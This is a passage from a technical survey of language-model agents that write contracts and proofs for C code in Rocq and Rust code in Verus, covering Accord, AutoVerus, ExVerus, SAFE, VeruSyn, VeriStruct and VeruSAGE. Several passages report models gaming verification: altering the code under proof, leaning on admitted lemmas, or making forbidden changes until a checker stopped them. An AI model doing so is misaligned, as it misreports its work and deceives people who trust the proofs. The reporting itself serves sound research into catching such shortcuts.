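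Li and colleagues prove that if every function satisfies its contract and every permitted call passes both conditions, a client that follows the protocol cannot cause a run-time error inside the library. The theorem assumes that calls neither overlap nor nest. The client's developers must still show that their program follows the protocol.

A protocol that forbade every call would also satisfy the theorem. Accord therefore constructs a sample sequence that uses each function at least once and proves that the conditions at each step are satisfiable. For the linked list, the sequence creates a list, adds 1, gets the length, removes 1 and frees the list.

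### Two phases and three responses to a stuck proof

Accord's first phase produces the contracts and the protocol (steps 1 to 4), and its second phase proves and revises them (steps 5 and 6).

1. An agent rewrites C constructs that VST does not support, such as `goto`. It must preserve the program's behavior, bugs included.
2. Working from callers to callees, the agent notes what each call can supply and what the caller needs back. It turns these demands into contracts in ordinary language and checks them against the code, including the states that failed calls leave behind.
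3. A person reviews the contracts and, for each precondition, the uses that it excludes.
4. Agents translate the approved contracts into Rocq, this time from callees to callers, and build the protocol.
5. Agents prove the function bodies and the protocol conditions, often in parallel.
6. Accord rebuilds all the proofs, looks for gaps and lists the trusted assumptions. A person compares the final contracts with the approved ones and can send them back.

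When a proof gets stuck in step 5, the agent has to decide why. If the proof needs a lemma or a better strategy, the agent keeps working on it and leaves the contract alone. If the agent suspects a gap in the contract, it goes back over the argument in ordinary language and looks for a concrete counterexample before revising the contract. If the C code itself is wrong, the agent must report the defect instead of writing a contract that hides it.

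For `list_length`, the counterexample is a list with too many elements. The agent would also have to explain why callers should guarantee the limit and which intended uses the new precondition rules out. On liblzma, a person approved each contract change before agents could use it, whereas Accord's agents can revise a contract and continue, with a person checking at the end.

Revising a contract can invalidate finished proofs. If `list_push` gets a new postcondition, every proof that relies on the old one needs checking again. A coordinating agent keeps the shared contracts, pauses the affected tasks and has those proofs rechecked.

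### A call order that hid an out-of-bounds read

The review of preconditions revealed a defect in openHiTLS, a cryptographic library that provides secure communication protocols and several algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. One of these algorithms is SLH-DSA, a hash-based digital signature scheme specified in NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024).

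In a simplified version of the code, `SetAlgId` chooses the algorithm and sets the required length of its random input, here 16 bytes. `SetRandBuf` accepts a random input only if it has the required length and stores a copy. `GetRandBuf` later reads a number of bytes equal to the required length. A new context starts with a required length of zero.

| Safe order | Required | Stored | Unsafe order | Required | Stored |
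|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NewCtx` | 0 | None | `NewCtx` | 0 | None |
| `SetAlgId` | 16 | None | `SetRandBuf`, 0 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| `SetRandBuf`, 16 bytes | 16 | 16 | `SetAlgId` | 16 | 0 |
| `GetRandBuf` | Reads 16 | 16 | `GetRandBuf` | Reads 16 | 0 |

In the unsafe order, `SetRandBuf` runs before `SetAlgId` and accepts a zero-byte input because the required length is still zero. If the allocator returns a valid pointer for a zero-byte request, the library then holds an empty buffer. `SetAlgId` raises the required length without changing the buffer, and `GetRandBuf` reads 16 bytes outside the buffer.

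Accord's contract for `SetRandBuf` required the caller to have already chosen an algorithm. The proof does not need this condition, because `SetRandBuf` itself is safe in either order. However, the condition led a reviewer to find that the C code accepted calls to `SetRandBuf` before an algorithm was chosen but could not handle that order. The library's developers fixed the defect on August 5, 2026 by replacing the stored buffer with one that exists only during a call to `GetRandBuf`.

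A precondition can rule out the calls that trigger a defect without fixing the defect. Key generation for Classic McEliece, another algorithm in openHiTLS, can leave part of the private key uninitialized if it fails to obtain random numbers, and a later comparison of two keys may read that part. Accord's protocol forbids the comparison after such a failure, so the safety proof succeeds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction does not repair the code or show that the library's developers intended it.

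The McEliece contracts contain a gap like the one in `list_push`. The contract for comparing keys does not preserve the fact that a public key is ready for use, so a client cannot in general justify encrypting with the key after a comparison. The sample sequence did not reveal this because it uses the key before the comparison.

### Memory safety for 259 functions

By November 2026, Li and colleagues had completed seven cases, not counting the defective SLH-DSA code. Most of the work used GLM-5.3-Flash, which Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes as an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026.

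| Code | Models | Functions | Lines of C | Lines of Rocq | Machine hours | Tokens (billions) | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | GLM-5.3-Flash | 10 | 135 | 9,565 | 21 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Red-black tree, safety | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12 | 287 | 17,531 | 157 | 7.3 | 3.62 |
| Contiki encryption | GLM-5.3-Flash | 10 | 360 | 27,857 | 259 | 16.1 | 0.57 |
| Classic McEliece | GLM-5.3 and Flash | 138 | 2,698 | 229,025 | 966 | 106.8 | 4.00 |
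| SHA-256 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 25 | 1,418 | 44,391 | 215 | 15.0 | 7.29 |
| ML-DSA | Six models | 55 | 1,502 | 142,152 | 668 | Lost | 8.00 |
| Red-black tree, functional | GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash | 9 | 226 | 30,096 | 408 | 63.1 | 2.00 |
| All | | 259 | 6,626 | 500,617 | 2,694.58 | 209.8 | 25.65 |

All 259 functions have complete proofs of memory safety, which here includes the absence of signed overflow and division by zero. The proofs depend on the preconditions and on assumptions about external functions. They also assume that the compiler does not use C's type rules to infer which pointers can refer to the same memory. openHiTLS and the Linux kernel turn that optimization off by default, but the theorems do not cover builds that turn it on.

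Five of the seven cases have an interface protocol. The first red-black tree has a `main` function instead, and ML-DSA has neither.

The 25.65 hours of review average about six minutes per function, and less than two minutes per function for Classic McEliece. The total is an estimate and excludes the work of building Accord, which has some 17,300 lines of Python and shell code alone. The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students with different amounts of experience, so the differences between cases partly reflect who reviewed them. Li and colleagues warn that the reviewers may have missed omissions or unjustified restrictions.

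### Functional correctness in two cases

A memory-safe function can still return wrong answers. Only the second red-black tree and ML-DSA have proofs about their results.

A red-black tree is a search tree that uses node colors to stay balanced. Li and colleagues wrote a textbook version in C for this case rather than using existing library code. Accord proved that insertion either adds the key and preserves the ordering and balance, or fails and leaves the tree unchanged. Search returns a null pointer exactly when the key is absent. The implementation has no function for deleting a single key, often the hardest operation on such trees.

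The tree has one dangerous function, which frees part of a tree without correcting the links to it. After such a call, Accord's protocol marks the whole tree as *poisoned* and forbids further searches and insertions in it, but other trees remain usable.

ML-DSA is a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An agent translated the standard into 1,662 lines of Rocq definitions, and experts reviewed all of them. Accord then proved that when key generation and signing succeed in the C code, they produce the results the standard prescribes, for one of the scheme's parameter sets. For signature checking, it proved that any signature the C code accepts is also valid under the mathematical definition. This is the direction that matters for preventing forgeries, but a function that rejected every signature would also satisfy this contract.

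The ML-DSA result also has more unproved premises. The proof of key generation relies on the assumed behavior of two functions that turn random bytes into numbers of the right size. The proof does not cover the code that computes the hash function SHAKE. Agents proved each function using the functional contracts of the functions it calls, but no single theorem joins these proofs. Li and colleagues call the case exploratory.

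### General agents on SHA-256

Li and colleagues tested what Accord adds to an ordinary coding agent by giving the SHA-256 code to OpenCode, the agent software on which Accord also runs. All three runs used GLM-5.3-Flash. In one, OpenCode received the code, the tools and a task description. In another, it also had a feature that keeps track of a goal and resumes work automatically.

| System | Functions proved, of 25 | Lines of Rocq | Machine hours | Tokens (billions) |
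|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 11 | 859 | 6 | 0.2 |
| OpenCode with a goal | 19 | 2,199 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Accord | 25 | 44,391 | 215 | 15.0 |

The 11 functions were the easy ones, and none contains a loop. Four only return an error code, five wrap a single external call, and two pass their arguments on to another function.

Some of OpenCode's contracts were also wrong. Its contract for initialization allowed the caller to pass a null pointer but required a complete data structure to exist at that address afterwards. The C code returns an error when the pointer is null, so no proof that the function meets this contract could succeed. The two functions that pass their arguments on have proofs, but they rely on the impossible contract.

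Other gaps were harder to see. OpenCode's own files contained no `Admitted`, the marker for a theorem without a proof, but they used a lemma ending with `Admitted` from an older part of VST. The build also reported success although six of the ten files it was supposed to check did not exist. Accord's final audit looks for such gaps.

The comparison leaves open whether general agents can do the task. OpenCode stopped by itself after using less than 2% of the tokens Accord used. When given a goal, it paused after waiting 30 minutes for background work, with 22 of its 50 rounds and part of its token budget left. The two OpenCode runs also used different versions of the software. Accord's workflow clearly kept the model working until it had finished, but an agent simply told to continue might have got further than 19.

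In Accord's own SHA-256 result, the protocol covers requests for a parameter only in a special case and does not cover requests that succeed.

### Where the machine time went

In every case for which Li and colleagues had a breakdown, proving, including the revisions it prompted, took over 82% of the machine time and 88% of the tokens. The three most demanding functions in each case took at least 61.7% of the time and 67.2% of the tokens spent on function proofs. The average time and token use per function is therefore a poor guide to what the next function will need.

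Much of the tool time was spent running Rocq, because agents change a proof, recompile it and recompile whatever depends on it. For the SHA-256 block compression function, the kernel's check of the finished proof exceeded the time limit even after all the tactics had succeeded. Splitting the proof into separately checked lemmas would help, as it would have with the repetitive proof of `lzma_decode`.

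The machine hours are approximate. Some totals include pauses and waits for reviewers, several experiments competed for memory, and Accord changed during the work. Each case ran once, so chance may account for some of the differences. A second SHA-256 run with the larger GLM-5.3 took 148 hours and 11 billion tokens, compared with 215 hours and 15 billion tokens with GLM-5.3-Flash, but one run of each is weak evidence that the larger model is more efficient.

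At Cloudflare's prices for GLM-5.3-Flash, the 15 billion tokens for SHA-256 would cost about $450 if all were cached input, meaning text the model had recently processed, and $2,250 if all were uncached input. Cloudflare charges $0.03 per million tokens for cached input, $0.15 for uncached input and $0.50 for output. Agents mostly reread earlier text, so the real cost is probably closer to the lower figure.

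Proofs with an SMT solver are far faster. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Frama-C that some of Accord's developers also worked on. The system gives each C function its own agent, which starts with guessed contracts for the functions that its function calls. If a caller needs a stronger postcondition, its agent requests one from the called function's agent, and any changed contract goes back to the callers for rechecking.

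With Claude Opus 4.5, Verdict took an average of 17 minutes on ten functions from Contiki. Frama-C proved all the run-time checks and 98.3% of the goals from the generated annotations. Accord took 259 hours for ten Contiki functions, but it proved every goal, and Rocq's kernel checked the result. Verdict would also not help with `list_push`, because Lin and colleagues exclude linked lists and other recursive data structures. It would also not help because a library without callers has no agent to request the stronger contract.

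## Generating proof annotations for small Rust programs in Verus

Accord's models write contracts and complete Rocq proofs. In most research on Verus, the Rust code and its contract are already fixed, and models only construct the proof. The programs are usually short, often a single function of about 20 lines.

### Invariants, assertions and lemma functions

Besides loop invariants, the model may have to write assertions and lemma functions. Given `assert(P)`, Verus proves P and can then use it as a known fact. A lemma function has its own precondition and postcondition but does nothing when the program runs. Once Verus has proved it, calling the lemma makes its postcondition available at that point in the proof.

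These annotations are *ghost code*, which Verus erases before compilation. Ghost code looks like Rust but follows different rules. Its integers have no size limit, so an index often needs the conversion `i as int`. It cannot call ordinary Rust functions, and it represents a vector `v` as a mathematical sequence, written `v@`. Models trained mostly on ordinary Rust often get these details wrong.

The example below follows one in *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The function counts the digits in a text, and its contract refers to a recursive definition that exists only as ghost code.

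```rust
spec fn digit_count(s: Seq<u8>) -> int
    decreases s.len(),
{
    if s.len() == 0 { 0 }
    else if is_digit(s.last()) { digit_count(s.drop_last()) + 1 }
    else { digit_count(s.drop_last()) }
}

fn count_digits(text: &Vec<u8>) -> (ret: usize)
    ensures ret == digit_count(text@),
{
    let mut count: usize = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < text.len()
        invariant
            i <= text.len(),
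            count <= i,
            count == digit_count(text@.subrange(0, i as int)),
        decreases text.len() - i,
    {
        if text[i] >= 48 && text[i] <= 57 { count += 1; }
        i += 1;
    }
    count
}
```

The last invariant clause requires `count` to equal the number of digits among the first `i` characters, and `count <= i` rules out overflow. The proof fails even though every annotation is true.

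On the text `a7b`, the last clause is about `a` before the second pass and about `a7` after it. By definition, `a7` contains one digit more than `a7` without its last character. The solver doesn't notice that removing the last character gives `a` again, because Verus keeps many facts about sequences out of the automatic search to save time. It therefore cannot prove that the loop preserves the clause. After the loop, it also fails to notice that the first `text.len()` characters are the whole text. Two assertions repair the proof:

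```rust
        i += 1;
        assert(text@.subrange(0, i - 1)
            == text@.subrange(0, i as int).drop_last());
    }
    assert(text@.subrange(0, i as int) == text@);
    count
}
```

### Drafting, refining and repairing with AutoVerus

AutoVerus, first posted in 2024, imitates how experts develop a Verus proof. Yang and colleagues interviewed several Verus developers and turned their advice into prompts for GPT-4o.

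In the first phase, GPT-4o writes five versions of the program with loop invariants. AutoVerus fixes simple type errors and discards versions that still do not compile. It ranks the others by how many functions Verus can verify, counting each loop as a function, and breaks ties by the number of errors. It then tries adding the annotations of each lower-ranked version to the best one and keeps any combination that scores higher.

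For one program with four loops, the best version lacked the fact `N < 1000`, so Verus could not rule out an overflow. Another version had that fact but did not state the length of an array, so Verus could not rule out an invalid access. AutoVerus combined the two versions, and the result passed. It also uses the Houdini method, which deletes annotations that fail to see whether the rest are enough.

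The second phase looks for four common mistakes in invariants. One prompt has the model copy facts about unchanging parameters from the precondition into every loop, and another has it add missing array lengths. Both help because Verus normally verifies a loop separately from the surrounding function. The other two prompts have the model correct the ranges in "for all" statements and look for invariants that hold only on some passes through the loop.

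The third phase repairs one error at a time. Each of its components, which Yang and colleagues call agents, is essentially a prompt with instructions for one type of error. AutoVerus repairs type errors first, because Verus cannot check a program that contains them. It then repairs possible overflows and invalid array accesses, because Verus does not try to prove other properties of an expression with such an error. AutoVerus makes up to ten repairs, and deletes an annotation that still fails after several of them.

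A function that returns the first `n` Fibonacci numbers needed five rounds. Its precondition guarantees that the `n`th number fits into 32 bits.

| Round | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invariant says the list already has `n` elements | Delete the clause and assert that the list has two elements before the loop |
| 2 | An addition may overflow | Assert a bound, using a new lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease |
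| 3 | The lemma's postcondition fails | Add two assertions as intermediate steps |
| 4 | One of these assertions fails | None that worked |
| 5 | The same assertion fails | Add more steps and restrict them to numbers above 1 |

GPT-4o also sometimes changed the program it was supposed to verify. In one benchmark task, a loop sets a total to zero on its first pass and adds `a[i]` on each later pass. GPT-4 tended to move the assignment to zero in front of the loop. The new version also adds `a[0]`, so for the array `[5, 1]` it returns 6 instead of 1.

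To check that the model has not changed the executable code, a tool called Lynette erases the ghost code from the original program and from the model's version and compares what is left. It also compares the contracts and searches for `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a statement without proof. Lynette rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates (12%).

### Results on Verus-Bench

Yang and colleagues built Verus-Bench to evaluate AutoVerus. Its 150 tasks come mainly from three collections that they translated or adapted: MBPP (short programming exercises), Diffy (programs with arrays and loops) and CloverBench (textbook examples). The other 23 come from Verus' tutorials and libraries. Yang and colleagues left out 88 candidate tasks that Verus could prove without any annotations.

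| Source | Tasks | Proved after drafting | After refining | After repair | AutoVerus total | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 78 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 68 | 43 |
| Diffy | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 5 |
| CloverBench | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Tutorials and libraries | 23 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 11 |
| All | 150 | 78 | 22 | 37 | 137 | 67 |

With the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, AutoVerus proved 137 tasks (91%), 122 of them on its first run and the rest within three runs. The proved tasks took 8.8 calls to the model on average. About half needed at most two calls, and a few needed more than 40. Running the whole benchmark cost about $37.

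The single-prompt baseline repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a complete proof, for up to ten minutes per task. Its prompt summarized the advice in AutoVerus's prompts and included the answers to four of the tasks. The baseline proved 67 tasks with a limit of 458 seconds per task, while AutoVerus proved as many with a limit of 22 seconds. But the baseline generated new proofs instead of repairing earlier ones, so part of the gap comes from AutoVerus's use of Verus's error messages, which a much simpler system could also use.

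The ablations suggest that every component matters. Among the 100 tasks solved in the first two phases, AutoVerus solved 12 fewer when GPT-4o, rather than the ranking, chose the best draft. It solved seven fewer when the prompts of those phases were merged into one. With a single general repair prompt, it solved only 17 of the 37 tasks that had needed repair.

These losses are probably overestimates, because Yang and colleagues tested the changed versions only on tasks that the full system had already solved, which gave the full system a perfect score. GPT-4o's answers vary, so a second run of the unchanged system would probably have missed some of these tasks too. A comparison of models on 30 randomly sampled tasks avoids this problem. AutoVerus proved 26 with GPT-4o, 26 with GPT-4 Turbo, 23 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 18 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The single prompt with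 GPT-4o proved 14.

Six of AutoVerus's 13 failures involved overflow. In one, a loop adds 64-bit integers to a 128-bit total. The human proof bounds the total by the largest 64-bit integer times the number of elements added so far. GPT-4o instead tried to prove directly that the next total would fit into 128 bits, which does not follow from the other facts. Five more tasks required lemmas from Verus's library that GPT-4o was not very familiar with, and the other two had complicated logic.

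### Repairing an invariant with a counterexample

Verus's message "invariant not satisfied before loop" does not give values for which the invariant fails. Counterexamples from the solver, Z3, are rarely readable. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a short function that finds a maximum, Verus produced a 7,083-line query and Z3 returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log.

ExVerus has the language model write a small Z3 script for the failing annotation. The script uses the program's own variables and sets details such as array length to fixed values. Z3 can then quickly find values that break the annotation.

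One of their examples is a loop like the one that GPT-4 rewrote. Every element of `a` is 1, and the postcondition requires `sum[0]` to be at most `N`. In simplified form, the failing proof is:

```rust
while i < N
    invariant sum[0] <= i,
{
    let total = if i == 0 { 0 } else { sum[0] + a[i] };
    sum.set(0, total);
    i += 1;
}
```

ExVerus found the counterexample `N = 2`, `i = 0`, `sum[0] = 1`. The caller may pass any starting value in `sum[0]`, and the loop has not yet reset it. The repaired invariant constrains `sum[0]` only after the first iteration.

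| Moment | `i` | `sum[0]` | `sum[0] <= i` | `i > 0 ==> sum[0] <= i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 1 | False | True |
| After the first pass | 1 | 0 | True | True |
| After the second pass | 2 | 1 | True | True |

The repaired invariant is still strong enough. `N` is positive, so when the loop ends, `i` equals `N` and `sum[0]` is at most `N`.

The model may also invent a false counterexample. To check a counterexample to an invariant, ExVerus copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the proposed values, and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. Verus then checks whether the expected assertion fails.

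The model next judges whether the program could reach the counterexample's state. If so, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing, as in the example. If not, the invariants are too weak to exclude the state and need strengthening. For example, one counterexample for the maximum function had the array −1, −1 and a maximum of 0, which the code could never produce. ExVerus generates several repairs and prefers those that rule out the most confirmed counterexamples.

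Yang, Sun and colleagues report that AutoVerus failed to solve the `sum[0]` example despite 16 attempts to fix this error. However, AutoVerus has a prompt for invariants that hold only on some passes through the loop, and it had proved all 38 Diffy tasks, including this one, in its own evaluation. The failure may have more to do with the newer version of Verus that they used, because AutoVerus's instructions refer to older error messages and Verus has since become stricter.

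The main comparison uses 146 of the 150 Verus-Bench tasks because the other four no longer verify. "Simple repair" means returning the error message to the model with a general repair prompt.

| Model | Simple repair | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 39.0% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3% | 24.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.2% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 32.2% | 74.7% |
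| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus proved only about seven more tasks than simple repair, the fairer baseline, and that difference could be due to chance. The gain was larger on 68 harder tasks adapted from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where ExVerus raised the success rate from 29.4% to 41.2%.

Counterexamples cannot help with every failure. In the first version of `count_digits`, all the annotations are true, so no real state of the program violates them, and the proof is only missing a hint for the solver. With GPT-4o, ExVerus proved 18% of the Verus-Bench tasks that require assertions, compared with 39% for AutoVerus, which has specific advice for such cases.

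### Reconstructing the solver's reasoning

A model can write annotations that Verus accepts without being able to explain why the proof works, because the Z3 solver fills in most of the steps. Xie and Wang built VCoT-Bench to test whether models can supply those steps. They had language models translate Z3's proofs of the Verus-Bench programs into readable Verus annotations, then checked the results with Verus. The expanded proofs had 6.5 times as many lines as the originals on average. Xie and Wang removed parts of them to create 1,988 tasks and had ten models fill the gaps.

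Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.6% when 10% of the proof blocks were missing and 17.2% when all of them were. It did best on missing invariants (68.7%), followed by lemmas (51.5%) and assertions (39.6%). Gaps in the middle of a proof were harder to fill than gaps at either end. Xie and Wang conclude that models rely more on the surrounding proof text than on deduction.

These scores measure how well a model reconstructs the solver's expanded reasoning, not how often it proves programs correct. Verus checks only the syntax of an answer, and GPT-5 mini judges whether its meaning is right. A model that gave only well-formed answers with the wrong meaning would still score 25%. A model could also lose credit for a short proof that Verus would accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 84% of the Verus-Bench tasks with simple repair, so its 17.2% here reflects difficulty reproducing the solver's work in one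 attempt, which Verus users seldom need to do.

Other evidence also suggests that assertions are difficult. AutoVerus's main prompt for failed assertions succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 92% for its prompt for invariants that fail at the end of a pass. An invariant often follows the visible structure of the loop, but the right assertion depends on which fact the solver failed to find.

### Training on synthetic programs and proofs

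AutoVerus needs detailed prompts partly because models have seen little Verus code. In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than 500 verified Rust files on GitHub, too few to fine-tune a model. Their system, SAFE, creates its own training data.

1. GPT-4o rewrites small programs in the part of Rust that Verus supports. Of 45,395 programs, 21,398 became usable.
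2. Models write contracts for them. SAFE keeps a contract if it accepts at least 80% of the test results and rejects at least 60% of deliberately altered ones. This produced 19,017 contracts.
3. GPT-4o writes the first proofs, and Verus discards those that fail. A month of continuous use yielded just over 1,000 verified functions.
4. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the open model DeepSeekCoder on these proofs and had it write more. After three rounds, they had 9,706 verified programs.

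SAFE also turns failed proof attempts into training examples for proof repair. Once it has a correct proof for a program, it combines each earlier faulty proof with Verus' error message and the correct proof.

The 60% threshold would be too low for judging whether real code is correct, but here the contracts serve only as exercises. Extremely weak contracts are still useless because proving them takes no annotations. When Chen and colleagues used unfiltered contracts for the last round of training, the success rate on the first answer fell from 43% to 30%.

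The evaluation of SAFE used 139 tasks from the same sources as Verus-Bench, except CloverBench. Fine-tuning raised DeepSeekCoder's success rate on the first answer from 9% to 43%, while GPT-4o reached 26% with a long expert prompt. With ten proofs and up to 100 repairs per task, the fine-tuned model proved 70.5% of the tasks.

SAFE never has more programs than it starts with. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) removes this limit with VeruSyn, in which a fine-tuned model generates the programs, contracts and proofs together. The model receives only the opening of its usual prompt and continues it. A round stops when 95% of the latest 500 programs duplicate earlier ones. To cover more of Verus' features, experts also wrote about 1,000 examples based on the Verus tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variations on each.

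After filtering, VeruSyn had 6.9 million verified programs. The filter also had to reject proofs in which the model had changed the contract or added assumptions, since training on these would have taught the model to do the same. The last part of the training data was 4,557 examples from the logs of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the agent found and corrected mistakes.

The table gives results on Verus-Bench for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without special training.

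| Model | First answer | Up to 600 answers, including repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on the synthetic programs only | 57% | 84% |
| Qwen, trained on the programs and agent logs | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 76% |

A cheap model can make up for a low success rate with many attempts. At the prices used in the comparison, a million output tokens cost $0.20 with Qwen and $15 with Sonnet. The agent logs made the first answer much worse on these small tasks but helped with parts of larger systems. Some Verus-Bench tasks come from the tutorial that guided VeruSyn's training data, so Qwen may have had an advantage on them.

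### Whether Verus-Bench still separates models

Verus-Bench still separates weak models from strong ones, but it probably no longer separates the strongest from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, proved all but 17 of the 146 tasks with ExVerus. Near 90%, a score on 146 tasks has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so newer models would have little room to score measurably higher when they can use error messages. There is more room when only the first answer counts, since Sonnet scored 46% that way.

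A Verus-Bench score also depends heavily on the prompts. In the VeruSyn comparison, o4-mini proved 17% of the tasks with up to 600 answers per task, but in the ExVerus comparison it proved 69% with at most ten rounds of simple repair. That gap is far larger than most differences between models, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

Newer evaluations use other tasks. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from large Rust systems and tests models up to Claude Opus 4.5. *SeVerus* (2026) compares agents on its own benchmark, with a limit of $5 and four hours per attempt. GPT-6 Sol substantially outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on that benchmark.

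## Proving parts of large Rust systems in Verus

A typical Verus-Bench program fits on one screen, but a function in an operating system relies on definitions from many files, and its contract often refers to an abstract model of the whole system's state. Its proof may also need the project's own lemmas. To test how well language models handle these conditions, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) extracted 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems for *VeruSAGE*. On average, the tasks are about 30 times as long as those in Verus-Bench.

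| Average per task | Verus-Bench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in total | 32 | 947 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 50 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.4 |

Loop invariants, the main difficulty in small programs, are rare here, although one loop in the Atmosphere operating system has 149 lines of them.

Large projects also have to keep up with changes to Verus. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verification code for CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Asterinas operating-system kernel, needed eight updates in six months to match new versions of Verus.

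### Abstract state in a ring buffer

A data structure is the smallest example of abstract state. A ring buffer, for example, stores a queue in a fixed-size array and wraps around to the start when it reaches the end. `head` is the index of the oldest element, and `tail` is the index of the next free slot. In Verus, a *view* maps this layout to a mathematical value, here the sequence of queued elements and the array's capacity.

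| Moment | Array | `head` | `tail` | Sequence in the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30, free, 10, 20 | 2 | 1 | 10, 20, 30 |
| After removing an element | 30, free, free, 20 | 3 | 1 | 20, 30 |
| After adding 40 | 30, 40, free, 20 | 3 | 2 | 20, 30, 40 |

With this view, the contract for adding an element can simply state that a successful call appends it to the sequence. The code also needs a *type invariant*, a condition that every value of the type must satisfy. For the ring buffer, the invariant requires `head` and `tail` to be valid indices, so the methods can use them safely.

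*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) has a model write the view, the type invariant, the contracts and the proofs. For the ring buffer, models sometimes proposed a view made of the raw array, `head` and `tail`. This is well formed, but every contract would then have to describe how the indices wrap around, so VeriStruct includes a step in which the model simplifies its view.

Because the model writes the contracts, it could also make them too weak. VeriStruct guards against this with user-supplied unit tests. Verus tries to prove each test's assertions from the contracts instead of running the test. If the contract for adding an element did not specify where the element goes, a test that removes it and checks its value would fail verification. The model would then have to strengthen the contract of the method called just before the failed assertion. The tests serve the same purpose as the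 `main` function missing from the linked-list library, but they expose only the weaknesses they exercise.

With OpenAI's o1 (December 2024 version), VeriStruct verified 10 of 11 modules and 128 of 129 functions, counting the tests. A simple loop that prompted the same model and fed back error messages verified 4 modules and 52 functions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 verified 8 modules and 102 functions. VeriStruct's two-module lead over Claude Code could easily be chance.

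In one case, the model also found a better abstraction than the experts. It described a bitmap as a single sequence of bits, which avoided the auxiliary functions the experts needed because they had described it as rows of 64 bits.

### How VeruSAGE turns a system into tasks

The eight systems include two operating-system projects, a memory allocator, a key-value store and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of machines. Yang and colleagues turned each suitable function or lemma into a separate file:

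1. They left out functions that Verus could prove without annotations and those that used a few especially complex features, including Verus's special notation for concurrent state machines.
2. They had Verus log every definition it used to prove the function, and copied these definitions into the file.
3. They kept the contracts of any functions and lemmas that the proof called, but removed their bodies and told Verus to trust them.
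4. They deleted the proof of the function itself.

The model therefore receives everything it needs in one file, including the statements of the lemmas that the human proof used. This makes the task easier than working in the original repository, because the model does not have to search the project or invent those lemmas. However, the file contains no finished proofs to imitate.

### A fixed workflow and a free agent

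Yang and colleagues tried two agent designs. The fixed workflow, VeruSAGE, adds about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus, which proved only 20% of these tasks. At each step, the model reads the errors and the history of earlier attempts and chooses a strategy, such as induction or splitting the proof into cases. It then uses a specialized prompt to apply that strategy to one error. VeruSAGE may accept a change that temporarily increases the number of errors, since replacing one hard statement with several easier ones can be progress. It stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

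The free agent is an ordinary coding agent with a one-paragraph prompt, most of which forbids cheating. It can run Verus, run a checker for forbidden changes, and search Verus's standard library. It decides what to try and when to stop.

| Model | Fixed workflow: proved | Cost per task | Free agent: proved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | $0.67 | 17% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | $0.52 | 50% | $1.30 |
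| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | $1.72 | 64% | $6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | $1.47 | 81% | $5.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 94% | $13.65 |

The results for the first four models date from December 2025, and Yang and colleagues added Opus 4.5 later.

The weaker models needed the fixed workflow partly because they often got the syntax wrong. As a free agent, o4-mini left syntax errors in 38% of its final proofs and GPT-5 in 16%, compared with 0.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The weaker models also stopped early. On the Kubernetes controller, o4-mini ran Verus 2.6 times per task on average and stopped within three minutes, whereas Sonnet 4.5 ran it 13.6 times and worked for over 12 minutes. The fixed workflow supplies syntax advice and prevents the model from stopping early. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model tested later, also did better in the fixed workflow, scoring 45% compared with 25% as a free agent.

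Sonnet 4.5 needed this help less, and the small steps slowed it down. In the fixed workflow, it found a proof for one function in the memory allocator after ten steps, but by then it had passed the 20-minute limit. As a free agent, it added 53 lines at once and finished in two and a half minutes, on its third try. Some of the workflow's disadvantage therefore comes from the time limit.

The free agent still relied heavily on its tools. Sonnet 4.5 completed only 21 tasks with a single run of Verus each, and it needed 50 runs for one task. Without the checker, Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden changes in 7% of tasks and Sonnet 4 did so in 14%. With the checker, the share fell below 1.5% for every model.

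Opus 4.5 proved about 110 more tasks than Sonnet 4.5, and its extra cost over the whole benchmark was about $62 per additional proof.

### Which systems were hardest

The table gives each model's results with the agent design that suited it better, which was the fixed workflow for o4-mini and GPT-5 and the free agent for the Claude models.

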